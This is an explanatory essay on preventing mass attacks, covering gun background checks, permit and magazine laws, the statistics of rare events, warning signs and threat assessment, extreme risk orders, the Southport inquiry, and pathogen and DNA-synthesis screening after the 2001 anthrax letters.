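A background check can stop only buyers with a disqualifying record, and the Las Vegas gunman had none. Most mass shooters, however, do have a criminal record. Of the 172 in the Violence Project's data, 64.5 per cent had one, and 62.8 per cent had a history of violence. About 61 had no criminal record, and about 89 are known to have bought guns legally, so at least 28 of the legal buyers must have had a criminal record.

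Some of those 28 probably bought guns before checks began, and others may have passed a check they should have failed, as Kelley did. But many criminal records don't disqualify a buyer, including most arrests without a conviction and most misdemeanours. Legislators could widen the disqualifying categories, but checks would then block far more people who would never have hurt anyone. They could also let courts act on a recent threat instead of a conviction, as some states now do.

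Records are more useful against ordinary violence because many people who commit it offend repeatedly. A conviction for one assault can keep a man from buying the gun he would have used in the next. Most mass shooters attack once, and 59 per cent of those in the database died at the scene. The vetting of scientists who work with dangerous pathogens has the same problem.

### Ordinary killings and mass shootings

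RAND, a research institute, has reviewed studies of American gun laws for ten years. The final edition of its review draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND (2026) is now more confident that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND still rates the evidence for this effect as "limited", but rates the evidence for background checks by dealers as "moderate".

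To get a permit, a buyer usually has to apply to the police or another agency, often with fingerprints, and wait for an answer. That gives officials more time and information than a dealer's phone call does. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 states and found fewer gun homicides where the law required permits. Extending background checks to private sales was not, on its own, associated with fewer gun homicides. States that require permits differ from the others in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that the permits caused the difference.

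The evidence on mass shootings is much thinner. In 2023 Rosanna Smart, one of the leaders of the RAND project, told Governing that only one policy, a ban on high-capacity magazines, had even limited evidence of reducing mass public shootings. These magazines let a gunman fire more rounds before reloading.

A 2020 study co-written by the criminologist James Alan Fox found that when a mass shooting occurred, states that banned large-capacity magazines had 38 per cent fewer deaths and 77 per cent fewer non-fatal injuries, according to the Sun Journal. It also found that states requiring gun permits had 60 per cent lower odds of a mass public shooting. A policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) therefore called permits promising for reducing the number of attacks, and magazine bans for reducing the number of victims. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada*, however, found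 no clear fall in attacks or deaths after the country introduced licensing and magazine limits.

Like a cockpit door, a magazine limit can work against an attacker nobody has reason to suspect. It could have slowed the Las Vegas gunman, who was such an attacker, but not by much if he had switched rifles, and he had more than 20 guns in his rooms. Attackers can also get round a ban. California prohibits high-capacity magazines, but police found four of them after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino in 2015.

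### Why the effect on mass shootings is so hard to measure

RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* points out that a law's effects are hard to detect because researchers have only 50 states to compare, and that effects on rare outcomes such as mass shootings are even harder to detect.

The Violence Project recorded about seven attacks a year in the last five years of its data. Ten average states would therefore expect about 14 attacks in ten years. Suppose all ten adopt a permit law that prevents 30 per cent of attacks, so that the expected number falls to about 10. If attacks occur independently, the standard deviation of a count that averages 14 is

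√14 ≈ 3.7

The law has saved many lives, but the number of attacks fell by only about one standard deviation. Even if the law had no effect on attacks, these states would have 10 or fewer about 18 per cent of the time.

Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, which here means seven attacks or fewer instead of the expected 14. A law that prevents 30 per cent of attacks would bring the number that low only about one time in four, so most studies of it would find no significant effect. Studies that did find one would overstate it, because a fall from 14 attacks to seven or fewer is a fall of at least 50 per cent. The 60 per cent figure for permits may be partly inflated in this way.

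Suppose the same ten states have 30,000 gun homicides over the ten years. If the killings were independent, the standard deviation would be about 170, so even a fall of 2 per cent, or 600 deaths, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. It would still be hard to show that the law caused the fall.

Counting deaths in mass shootings instead of attacks makes a law's effect even harder to measure. These shootings killed an average of 51 people a year from 2010 to 2019, and the Las Vegas shooting accounted for more than a tenth of the decade's total. A study of magazine bans could reach a different answer if that gunman had attacked in California instead of Nevada.

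### What a partial barrier could do

Supporters of checks can reply that checks are useful even if some people get around them. Over 80 per cent of the attackers in the Violence Project were in a crisis before the shooting, and many were suicidal. If a refusal or delay keeps someone from getting a gun until the crisis passes, the attack may never happen. Others might give up because they don't know anyone who would sell them a gun, or might attack with a less deadly weapon.

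In 2021 a federal judge accepted an argument of this kind in a lawsuit that families from Sutherland Springs had brought against the government. The government's lawyers said Kelley could have found guns elsewhere. The judge held that being refused a gun would more likely than not have deterred him from the attack, and put 60 per cent of the responsibility on the government.

A failed background check did not stop the gunman who killed seven people around Midland and Odessa, Texas, in August 2019. He failed the check in 2014 and later bought a rifle from a private seller, who did not have to run one. We can't know whether he would have attacked sooner if he had passed.

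Buyers who are refused face few other consequences. The FBI sends every denial to the ATF, which referred 9,009 of them to its field offices in 2023. By the end of that year, prosecutors had obtained 14 indictments and five convictions. Since 2022 the FBI has also had to alert local police within 24 hours of a denial, but the police do not have to act.

Investigators could provide better evidence by routinely recording when each mass shooter bought his guns and whether he had previously tried and failed to buy any. A waiting period would look more promising if many bought their guns only a few days before the attack, and less promising if most prepared for months, as the Las Vegas gunman did.

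The three-day rule also offers a natural experiment. Some disqualified buyers are refused before the deadline, while others get a gun because a court clerk answered too late. If the clerk's speed has little to do with how dangerous the buyer is, researchers could compare how many people in each group later commit violent crimes. Both groups would include too few mass shooters to compare. But if the refused buyers committed shootings as often as those who got their guns, it would be hard to believe that the same refusal stops someone determined to carry out a massacre.

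## Warning signs before mass attacks

A background check covers only a buyer's official record, but the people around a future attacker often know much more. His girlfriend may know that he beats her, or a colleague may have heard him say that he wants to shoot everyone at work. These signs provide the best argument against the claim that everyday defences must fail against rare attacks. If most mass attackers commit smaller offences first, or tell someone what they intend, then police, schools and employers could stop them in the course of ordinary work, without having to pick a mass murderer out of a whole population.

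### What attackers did beforehand

The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks in the United States from 2016 to 2020, each of which killed or injured at least three people. Police had previously arrested or charged 64 per cent of the 180 attackers, not counting minor traffic offences, and 38 per cent had faced charges for violence. At least 41 per cent had a history of domestic violence, but only 16 per cent had faced charges for it. About three-quarters had alarmed other people or made threatening or otherwise worrying statements.

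The FBI's study is smaller but draws on better records. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used police files on 63 people who attacked between 2000 and 2013. Someone had noticed worrying behaviour in every case. Leakage, in which an attacker reveals to others beforehand that they intend to do harm, occurred in 56 per cent of cases. But only 35 per cent of the adults had a criminal conviction, and few of the convictions were for violence.

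Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, looked for leakage among 170 attackers in the Violence Project's database. They found it in 79 cases, but only 35 attackers, about one in five of the 170, had mentioned a shooting. The other 44 who leaked had threatened violence in general terms. Leakage was most common among young attackers. It was also more common among those who attacked primary or secondary schools (12 of 13) than among those who attacked outdoors (two of 14).

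Terrorists who act alone also tend to tell others about their intentions. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) covers 119 of them in the United States and Europe. Of these, 64 per cent had told friends or relatives that they intended to do something connected with terrorism.

| Study | Attackers | Earlier offences | Noticed by others | Leakage or threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Secret Service | 180 | 64 per cent arrested or charged | 76 per cent showed worrying behaviour or made worrying statements | 42 per cent threatened to harm someone |
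| Silver and colleagues | 63 | 35 per cent of adults convicted | All showed worrying behaviour | 56 per cent |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 | Not covered | Not covered | 46 per cent |
| Gill and colleagues | 119 | 41 per cent convicted | 79 per cent had known extremist beliefs | 64 per cent |

Some of the variation comes from definitions, since many people who are arrested are never convicted. Some also comes from the choice of cases. The terrorism study includes plotters whom police caught in time, in some cases because they talked. Suppose 60 of 100 plotters talk and police stop 20 of those 60. Of the 80 who attack, 40 will have talked, so a study of completed attacks would find leakage in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent in a study of all plotters.

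*Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)* (Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale, 2026) describes a newer dataset of 171 mass public shootings. The dataset includes only shootings with confirmed leakage or another confirmed warning behaviour, so it can't show how common leakage is.

### The people who make threats and never attack

These studies estimate what share of attackers made threats. A police officer who receives a report of a threat needs to know what share of people who make threats will attack, and the two shares can be very different.

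Suppose that a country of 260 million adults has 40 mass attackers a year, that half of them leak their intentions beforehand, and that 200,000 people a year say something a listener could reasonably take as a threat of serious violence. Twenty of those 200,000 people, or one in 10,000, would carry out a mass attack. If 2 million people made such statements, the share would fall to one in 100,000, and if 20,000 did, it would rise to one in 1,000. In all three cases, a researcher who studied only the attackers would find that half had leaked their intentions.

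Bayes' rule applies here too, but leakage still has some value as a warning sign. In the first version of the example, a random adult has a one in 6.5 million chance of being an attacker. A threat makes an attack about 650 times more likely, raising the chance to about one in 10,000, which is enough to justify talking to the person but not locking him up.

An arrest record is a far weaker sign. Robert Brame and colleagues estimated in 2014 that police had arrested 38 per cent of white American men and 49 per cent of black American men by the age of 23. Nearly all mass attackers are men. If about 40 per cent of men have an arrest record and 64 per cent of attackers do, a man with a record is only about 1.6 times as likely to carry out an attack as men in general.

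Recent arrests are no better as a predictor of mass attacks. Of the 180 attackers the Secret Service studied, 35 had faced charges in the year before they attacked, an average of seven a year. American police made about 10 million arrests in 2019, which is more than a million for each attacker who had recently faced charges.

One of the seven in 2020 shows that an everyday defence can work well without preventing anything worse. A 23-year-old man used someone else's account to order $57 worth of burgers and corn dogs from a fast-food restaurant. The account's owner noticed and phoned the restaurant, whose staff gave police the man's number plate. Police arrested him that night, and he posted $150 bail the next day. Two days later he returned to the restaurant, killed two employees and injured two others, which the police could not have predicted from a $57 fraud.

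Some apparent warning signs may be just as common among people who never attack anyone. Of the attackers the Secret Service studied, 93 per cent had been through at least one serious source of stress in the previous five years, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public who answered an online survey. The public reported recent stressful events more often than researchers found them among the terrorists. The comparison is imperfect, because people know more about their own troubles than researchers can learn about a terrorist from court papers and newspapers. Still, it shows that a figure like 93 per cent can mislead without a comparison group. Extremist contacts and attitudes that excuse violence were more common among the terrorists, but no single factor predicted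 terrorism.

The U.S. Secret Service itself states that nobody can use these behaviours to predict violence, and Silver and colleagues warn readers not to treat their findings as a checklist.

### Starting from a report

Threat assessment is a structured judgement of whether a particular person is moving towards violence. Like the subject-based analysis that Jonas and Harper preferred to data mining, it starts from someone who has already given cause for concern, so it avoids searching the whole population. The Secret Service developed the method in the 1990s to protect public officials, and many schools, employers and police forces now use it.

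A team, often drawn from the police, mental health services and the person's school or workplace, first finds out what he said and to whom. It then looks for signs of planning, such as choosing a target, obtaining a weapon, studying earlier attacks or starting to give away his possessions. The team also asks what has gone wrong in his life, because the answer may suggest a remedy. The team might arrange treatment, help to settle a dispute at work, ask his family to lock up their guns or, if he has committed a crime, have him arrested.

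Some teams use a formal guide called TRAP-18. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes its eight warning behaviours, which suggest that an attack may be near, and its ten longer-standing characteristics. The guide helps assessors decide which of several people who have raised concern needs attention first.

The table continues the example of 200,000 threats. It assumes that listeners report half of them, that a quick check clears 95 per cent of the people reported and that a full assessment clears 90 per cent of the rest. Each step also wrongly clears a fifth or a quarter of the real attackers.

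| Stage | People remaining | Future attackers among them | Share who will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make a threat | 200,000 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Someone reports it | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A quick check leaves some concern | 5,000 | 8 | 1 in 625 |
| A full assessment leaves serious concern | 500 | 6 | 1 in 83 |

The numbers are invented, apart from the half who leak, but they illustrate why the method is workable, since police could monitor 500 people. Many of the 494 who would never carry out a mass attack may still be a danger to themselves or their families, so the effort spent on them isn't wasted. Unlike the German search for sleepers, a threat assessment uses what a person has said and done.

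The system in this example also misses 34 of the 40 attackers. Twenty never made a threat, ten made one that nobody reported, and the assessors wrongly cleared four. If listeners reported every threat, the system would find 12 attackers instead of six. With perfect assessors but no change in reporting, it would find ten.

Reporting seems to be a weak point. Silver and colleagues found no case in which a bystander had told the police about leakage, although in four cases someone had reported a direct threat. The people most likely to notice were partners, relatives, friends and classmates, who may be loyal to the attacker, refuse to believe he means it or fear what will happen to him. Companies can also have to decide whether to tell the police, as an AI developer did when it banned the chatbot account of someone who later carried out an attack.

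Even a worried relative who calls the police may not know enough to make them act. In 2019 a 21-year-old man legally bought a rifle 45 days before he killed 23 people at a shop in El Paso, Texas. His mother's lawyers said she phoned the police a few days after the purchase because she thought he was too young and inexperienced to have the rifle. An officer asked whether he was suicidal or had threatened anyone. She said no, and the officer told her that her son was allowed to own the gun. If police acted on calls with answers like hers, they would have to investigate a great many young men with new rifles.

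### Temporary removal of guns

In more than 20 American states, a court can act on a threat even if the person has committed no crime. A police officer, or in some states a relative, asks a judge for an extreme risk protection order. The judge can usually issue a temporary order the same day and must then hold a hearing at which the person can object. A full order typically bars the person from having or buying guns for up to a year. These orders can therefore apply to people like many of the attackers in the previous section, whose records did not prevent them from buying guns legally.

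Garen Wintemute, a doctor who studies gun violence, and colleagues reported in 2019 on the first years of California's law. They obtained court records for 159 people and found 21 cases in which someone had sought an order to prevent a mass shooting. None of the threatened attacks had taken place by August 2019.

This is encouraging, but it says little about whether the orders worked. If each of the 21 would otherwise have had a 1 in 83 chance of attacking, as in the last row of the table, the chance that none of them would have attacked anyway is

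(82/83)^21 ≈ 0.78

Even if each of the 21 had a one in ten chance of attacking, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that none of them did. The result is good evidence only against the view that most of these people would have attacked and that the orders made no difference.

April Zeoli and colleagues (2022) collected a much larger set of 6,787 petitions from six states. In 662 of them, about 10 per cent, the person had threatened to kill at least three people, and schools were the most common target. If those 662 people also had a 1 in 83 chance of attacking, orders that always worked would have prevented about eight attacks, though nobody could say which eight people would have attacked. The researchers did not measure how many attacks the orders prevented.

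The same difficulty affects studies of foiled plots. In earlier research, the Secret Service found that 82 per cent of the averted school attacks it examined were discovered because someone reported what a plotter had said. But plots that nobody reports are likely either to go ahead or to end without anyone learning of them, and neither kind appears in a list of averted attacks. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often plots are discovered. Some of the plotters in the study might also have given up on their own.

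Suicides are common enough to give clearer evidence. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Connecticut's 1999 law, the first such law, had prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 times that police removed someone's guns. If the estimate is roughly right, states can justify these orders without proving that they stop massacres, much as hospitals can justify disease reporting by its use against influenza.

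An order works only if someone applies for it and the police enforce it. In June 2021 a 17-year-old in New York State wrote at school that he planned a murder-suicide. Police took him to a hospital, which released him after an evaluation, and nobody asked a court for an order. He later bought a rifle legally, and in May 2022 he killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Even when officials act, they may fail to get the guns. Twelve of the attackers the Secret Service studied had had a gun or permit taken away or been ordered to surrender a weapon, and nine of them still used guns in their attacks. One had handed his guns to a friend instead of the police.

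### The Southport attack

Few mass attackers have given the authorities as many warnings as Axel Rudakubana. On 29 July 2024, aged 17, he attacked a children's dance class with a knife in Southport, north-west England. He killed three girls aged six, seven and nine and wounded eight other children and two adults.

In October 2019, when he was 13, he admitted taking a knife to school, and the school expelled him. In early December a teacher at his next school referred him to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists, partly because he had looked up school shootings online. A few days later he went back to his old school and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick. His school made two more referrals to Prevent in 2021. Jacques (2026) reported in *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* that each time Prevent declined to pass his case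 to Channel, the panel of local agencies that arranges support for people at risk.

Police had another opportunity to stop the Southport attacker on 17 March 2022, when his family reported him missing and officers found him on a bus with a knife. He told them that he wanted to stab someone, and they took him home. The chairman of the public inquiry, the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, concluded that officers should have arrested him and that an arrest would have led to a search of his home, according to IBTimes UK's *Southport Inquiry Finds the Murders of Three Girls 'Foreseeable and Avoidable'*. After the murders, police found the poison ricin in the home, along with an al-Qaeda training manual that prosecutors said he had possessed since August 2021.

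The Southport Inquiry's first report, published in April 2026, identified five fundamental problems. No organisation took responsibility for the risk the attacker posed, and agencies recorded and shared information badly. Professionals excused his behaviour because of his autism, nobody intervened in what he did online, and his parents failed to act on what they knew. A week before the murders, his father stopped him from taking a taxi to his old school but did not tell the police.

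Some of these judgements were harder at the time than they look in hindsight. Prevent received about 6,300 referrals in the year to March 2020, and hardly any of those people went on to kill. Closing the case might have been reasonable if staff had known only that a boy had searched for school shootings. But a boy who repeatedly carries knives, attacks a pupil and says he wants to stab someone belongs to a much smaller and more dangerous group. Fulford wrote that the warnings pointed to "some form of grave violence", not that anyone could have predicted an attack on a dance class. Grave violence is much more common than mass murder and therefore easier to foresee.

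Prevent had not been set up for that broader task, and its staff were unsure what to do with people who were drawn to violence but had no particular ideology. The inquiry accepted that this uncertainty mattered, but still called the rejection of the Southport attacker's first referral "simply the wrong decision" (Newswav, *Southport killer’s parents ‘bear considerable blame’ for ‘preventable’ attack, damning report finds*). More reporting would not have solved the problem, because bystanders had already reported him and the agencies that received the reports passed him on to one another.

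The second phase of the Southport inquiry is considering whether a single agency should monitor high-risk young people and whether all public services should use the same method to assess them. It is due to report in spring 2027, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi agency arrangement*. The UK government has accepted all of the first report's recommendations for central government.

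Schools still have the same difficulty. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) found that at least 65 per cent of the children referred to Prevent by schools and colleges were sent back to them. In October, an education department official told the Southport inquiry that the present system was "not working" for schools (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*). A week earlier, the inquiry heard that councils need guidance on violent people so that they don't have to decide who is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*).

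### Organised groups and attackers who keep quiet

The evidence on warning signs is mostly about attackers who were angry, alone and not especially skilled. Lone attackers carried out 97 per cent of the attacks in the Secret Service's study, and about half had a personal grievance, such as a feud with neighbours or the loss of a job. Someone who spends years preparing to kill thousands of people might behave very differently.

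Some attackers hide their intentions successfully. The man who killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 had posted hateful messages online for months. But *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study, found that he avoided stating any violent plan until one minute before he went in. Another attacker, in the Secret Service's study, looked up whether anyone monitors Google searches and whether gun shops report suspicious customers. Attackers can also learn which signs to hide from public campaigns that tell bystanders what to report.

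There is some evidence that even the most dangerous attackers and the most careful planners sometimes reveal their intentions beforehand. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who leaked their intentions killed more people on average than those who didn't, 8.5 compared with 6.1. Of the 46 who had planned extensively, 65 per cent had leaked, compared with about 40 per cent of the others. These differences may partly reflect the sources, because reporters and police investigate the deadliest attacks most thoroughly and so are more likely to discover both a plan and an earlier threat.

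*Lone Actor Terrorism* (Binder, Kenyon and Baker Beall, 2022) reports that lone terrorists go longer than members of groups between their first preparations and their arrest. One reason may be that a group has more people who might talk, and its members have to communicate with each other. But a group can also choose its recruits, punish those who talk and keep outsiders away.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did all of this and still left evidence of serious crimes. In 1989, members murdered a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994, they released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Neighbours complained of foul smells from the sect's compound that summer, and police found traces of sarin by-products in the soil nearby. A newspaper reported the find on 1 January 1995. The police were preparing to raid the compound when the sect released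 sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Skilled groups can escalate too, not just unskilled people acting alone. The sect had chemists and money, but its efforts to kill its enemies and test its weapons led to crimes that the police could investigate. Those investigations were too slow. Faster ones might have prevented the subway attack even if nobody had predicted it.

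A skilled person who works alone may need no accomplices, no trial attack and no crime that anyone would notice. He could still tell someone what he intends, as many lone terrorists do. If he doesn't, other people can report only behaviour that seems suspicious to them. A flatmate who finds a rifle and a list of names has an obvious reason to call the police, but a colleague who sees a microbiologist growing bacteria in the evening may think only that he is working late.

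## The 2001 anthrax letters and professional norms in the life sciences

In September and October 2001 Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, spent late nights and weekends alone in the rooms where he kept anthrax bacteria, which he had not done before. The FBI later concluded that he had been preparing the anthrax letters. A colleague who noticed his hours could easily have found an innocent explanation, because Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years and the vaccine programme was in trouble.

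Few people work with dangerous pathogens, and their employers and colleagues have to trust them. Nearly all of them accept a strong professional norm against using disease as a weapon, and anyone caught breaking it would lose a reputation built over a career. If norms and reputation can prevent mass-casualty attacks in any field, they should be able to do so in this one.

### Five deaths and no trial

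Someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The dead were a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman who probably caught the disease from contaminated mail. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a large postal centre in Washington stayed shut for more than two years. Doctors mistook some of the first infections for spider bites and other minor problems, and more than two weeks passed before anyone recognised anthrax.

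Many mass shootings have killed more people than the anthrax letters did. The sender may not have wanted many deaths, since the first letters included advice to take penicillin. But if the FBI identified the right man, he obtained a potential weapon of mass murder in the course of his ordinary work.

Investigators made preliminary inquiries about 1,040 people and looked closely at more than 400 of them. Many people told the FBI that they suspected Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same laboratory, and by August 2002 it was widely known that he was under investigation. He was innocent and had never had access to the rooms that held the material. The government later agreed to pay him several million dollars to settle a lawsuit. Ivins kept his job during the years when Hatfill was under suspicion.

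By 2007 investigators had traced the anthrax to a batch that Ivins had made and looked after. They then ruled out everyone else with access to it. The Justice Department was preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins killed himself in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence.

The scientific part of that evidence is weaker than the government first suggested. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported a National Research Council committee's finding that the science could not by itself settle where the anthrax came from. According to the Associated Press (2011), the committee thought the evidence fitted the FBI's conclusion but was less definitive than investigators had said. The case against Ivins therefore also rests on circumstantial evidence, such as his hours in the laboratory and his behaviour afterwards. If the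 FBI was wrong about him, his history can't explain the attack, but it still shows how little the Army knew about a man who handled deadly bacteria.

### What doctors and employers knew

In 2009 a federal judge ordered a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists to study Ivins's mental health records. According to Lawfare, the panel concluded that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. The panel also said the attacks could have been anticipated and prevented (KUNC, 2011).

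Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, two years before he started at the laboratory with a "secret" clearance, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. He told clinicians that he had committed break-ins. In court papers quoted by the US Department of Justice, one therapist stated that he had a history of homicidal threats and plans going back to graduate school, and that an earlier psychiatrist had called him homicidal. Friends knew from his emails that he was under great strain in the months before the letters.

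None of this reached anyone who would take away his access. Ivins did not disclose his illness on medical forms, and officials did not follow up his troubling behaviour, according to The Washington Times (2011). Good Morning America reported that the panel found the disqualifying information was in his medical record and staff could have obtained it, but nobody pursued it. When the attacks happened, the psychiatrist who had treated him in the 1970s immediately wondered whether he was behind them. The FBI suspected Ivins as early as 2004 but did not question any of his past or present clinicians until July 2008.

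The clearance system did no better after the attacks than before them. The Army granted Ivins another clearance in September 2004, and it did not have to reinvestigate laboratory workers periodically until 2009, a spokeswoman told CBS News. He lost access to the type of anthrax used in the letters only in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggested that the FBI may have avoided a formal clearance review because it would have alerted him, and that relatives and co-workers may have been reluctant to report him.

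One late warning did lead to action. On 9 July 2008 Ivins told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him. A hospital then committed him against his will, and agents who searched his home found a bullet-proof vest and hundreds of rounds of ammunition. The panel believed that only this commitment prevented a mass shooting. Unlike the earlier warnings, this threat was recent and specific, and it came when the authorities were already watching him.

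The panel's confidence that the letters were preventable deserves some suspicion, because its members knew who the suspect was before they read his file. Its chairman had also advised the original investigation, as the critical blog emptywheel (2011) pointed out. The panel counted question marks that Ivins had written beside some questions on a 1987 form among the signs that should have raised doubts, though plenty of harmless people must have done the same.

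A rule against approving anyone with a psychiatric history would have excluded Ivins, but it would also have excluded many people who posed no threat. About 13,000 people had approval to work with the most dangerous agents in the United States at the end of 2012. Suppose that a fifth of them had sought psychiatric help, and that one of those was a future attacker. The rule would remove 2,600 people to stop one, and it would give everyone else a reason to avoid treatment or lie about it. If laboratories instead asked about threats or plans to kill, and one person in 500 had such a history, they would have to assess only 26 people.

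These numbers are invented, but such a small group is much easier to screen than a whole country, and taking someone off pathogen work for a month while an assessor asks questions does far less harm than arresting them. It also doesn't require anyone to predict an attack. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a bioterrorist profile exists. An Army official who knew about the break-ins and threats would not have needed such a profile to keep Ivins away from anthrax.

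### Checks on people with access

American rules on dangerous pathogens began with a May 1995 case that Morse (2015) describes in *Pathogen Security*. An Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria from a supplier, using the letterhead of a laboratory that was actually his house. He then rang to complain that the delivery was late. Staff at the supplier grew suspicious of the experiments he described and alerted federal health officials. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law had prohibited him from buying the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

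Congress responded in 1996 with a law under which laboratories had to register before sending or receiving listed agents. A laboratory that already held one and never shipped it could stay off the register. So the list of laboratories with anthrax that the FBI asked for in 2001 was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 closed that loophole. They also barred certain people from possessing listed agents, using categories much like those that bar people from buying guns, and required everyone with access to pass an FBI check. The laboratory sends the person's form and fingerprints to a special FBI group, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

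This check would probably not have stopped Ivins. He had received mental health treatment, but on mental health grounds the law bars only people who have been committed to an institution or found mentally unfit by a court or similar body, and he had not been committed before July 2008. He kept his access for more than four years after the new rules took effect, so he presumably passed the check.

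Personnel reliability programmes repeatedly check whether someone is still fit to handle dangerous material. The Army's version, called biosurety, is meant to prevent theft and misuse. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* recommends screening people before employment and then having everyone with access keep watching each other for signs such as aggression, depression or severe stress. The method depends on colleagues being willing to report each other, and when threat assessment fails, it is usually because they were unwilling to.

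Continued checks matter because even an extremely strong norm leaves some risk. Suppose that each of 13,000 people has only a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in any year. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^130,000 ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. Halving the number of people with access would reduce the risk about as much as making each of them twice as trustworthy.

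Scientists have criticised the rules as burdensome and doubted their effect. Morse reports concerns that they hamper research and international collaboration, and that a trained microbiologist might get round them. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that the rules could leave society more vulnerable by slowing work on vaccines and treatments needed in an attack or a natural epidemic.

Beatrice Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that research on anthrax and Ebola had become two to five times more expensive per published paper after the new laws. But the number of papers and researchers had grown, and funding had risen so fast that the rise itself may explain some of the lost efficiency. The evidence on the laws' benefits is even weaker, because insider attacks are too rare to measure a change in how often they happen.

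*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in August 2026, warns that heavy surveillance of staff may erode trust and discourage them from reporting concerns. It recommends confidential reporting and accessible mental health care alongside background checks. That seems right given what Ivins left off his forms, since a scientist who expects to lose his career if he admits to an illness has a strong reason to hide it.

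### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. This dual-use technology serves vaccine research but could also be used to make a dangerous pathogen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace concern about this partly to 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer.

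DNA synthesis companies began screening orders in the late 2000s, before any government required it. They compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, they can ask what the order is for and refuse it if the answer is unconvincing. False alarms mean some paperwork and a delay for legitimate customers, so companies can tolerate many of them.

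The founders of DNA screening were trying to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened, not drawing on experience with small attacks. Companies adopted screening out of concern about misuse, but also to protect their reputations and prepare for regulation. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common procedures, partly so that a customer refused by one company could not go to another. The consortium now has 36 members with about 80 per cent of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

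Even with 80 per cent of the market covered, an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. If he picks suppliers at random and a refusal has no consequences, his chance of finding one within five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If suppliers report every refusal and the police act on the reports, he gets only one attempt, with a 20 per cent chance of success. Sharing reports can therefore reduce his chances more than signing up a few more companies.

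Large companies also hold a larger share of the market than their number alone would suggest. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Screening is known to leave out some orders, suppliers and equipment.

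Governments have started to turn the norm into law, though no binding global standard exists.

| | Rules in late 2026 | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November, in full force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Loss of funding and exclusion for up to five years |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, but it is addressed to all suppliers and users | None |
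| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue |

Britain's voluntary guidance recommends that suppliers verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

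The main advance in the American policy is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify suppliers' screening systems and test them with simulated attacks. Under the 2024 rules it replaces, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, as the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Suppliers must also check customers, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The Federal Aviation Administration also tested its checkpoints but did too little about the bad results, so much depends on whether the institute can get a supplier removed from the approved list. The institute's duties are also subject to available funding, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes.

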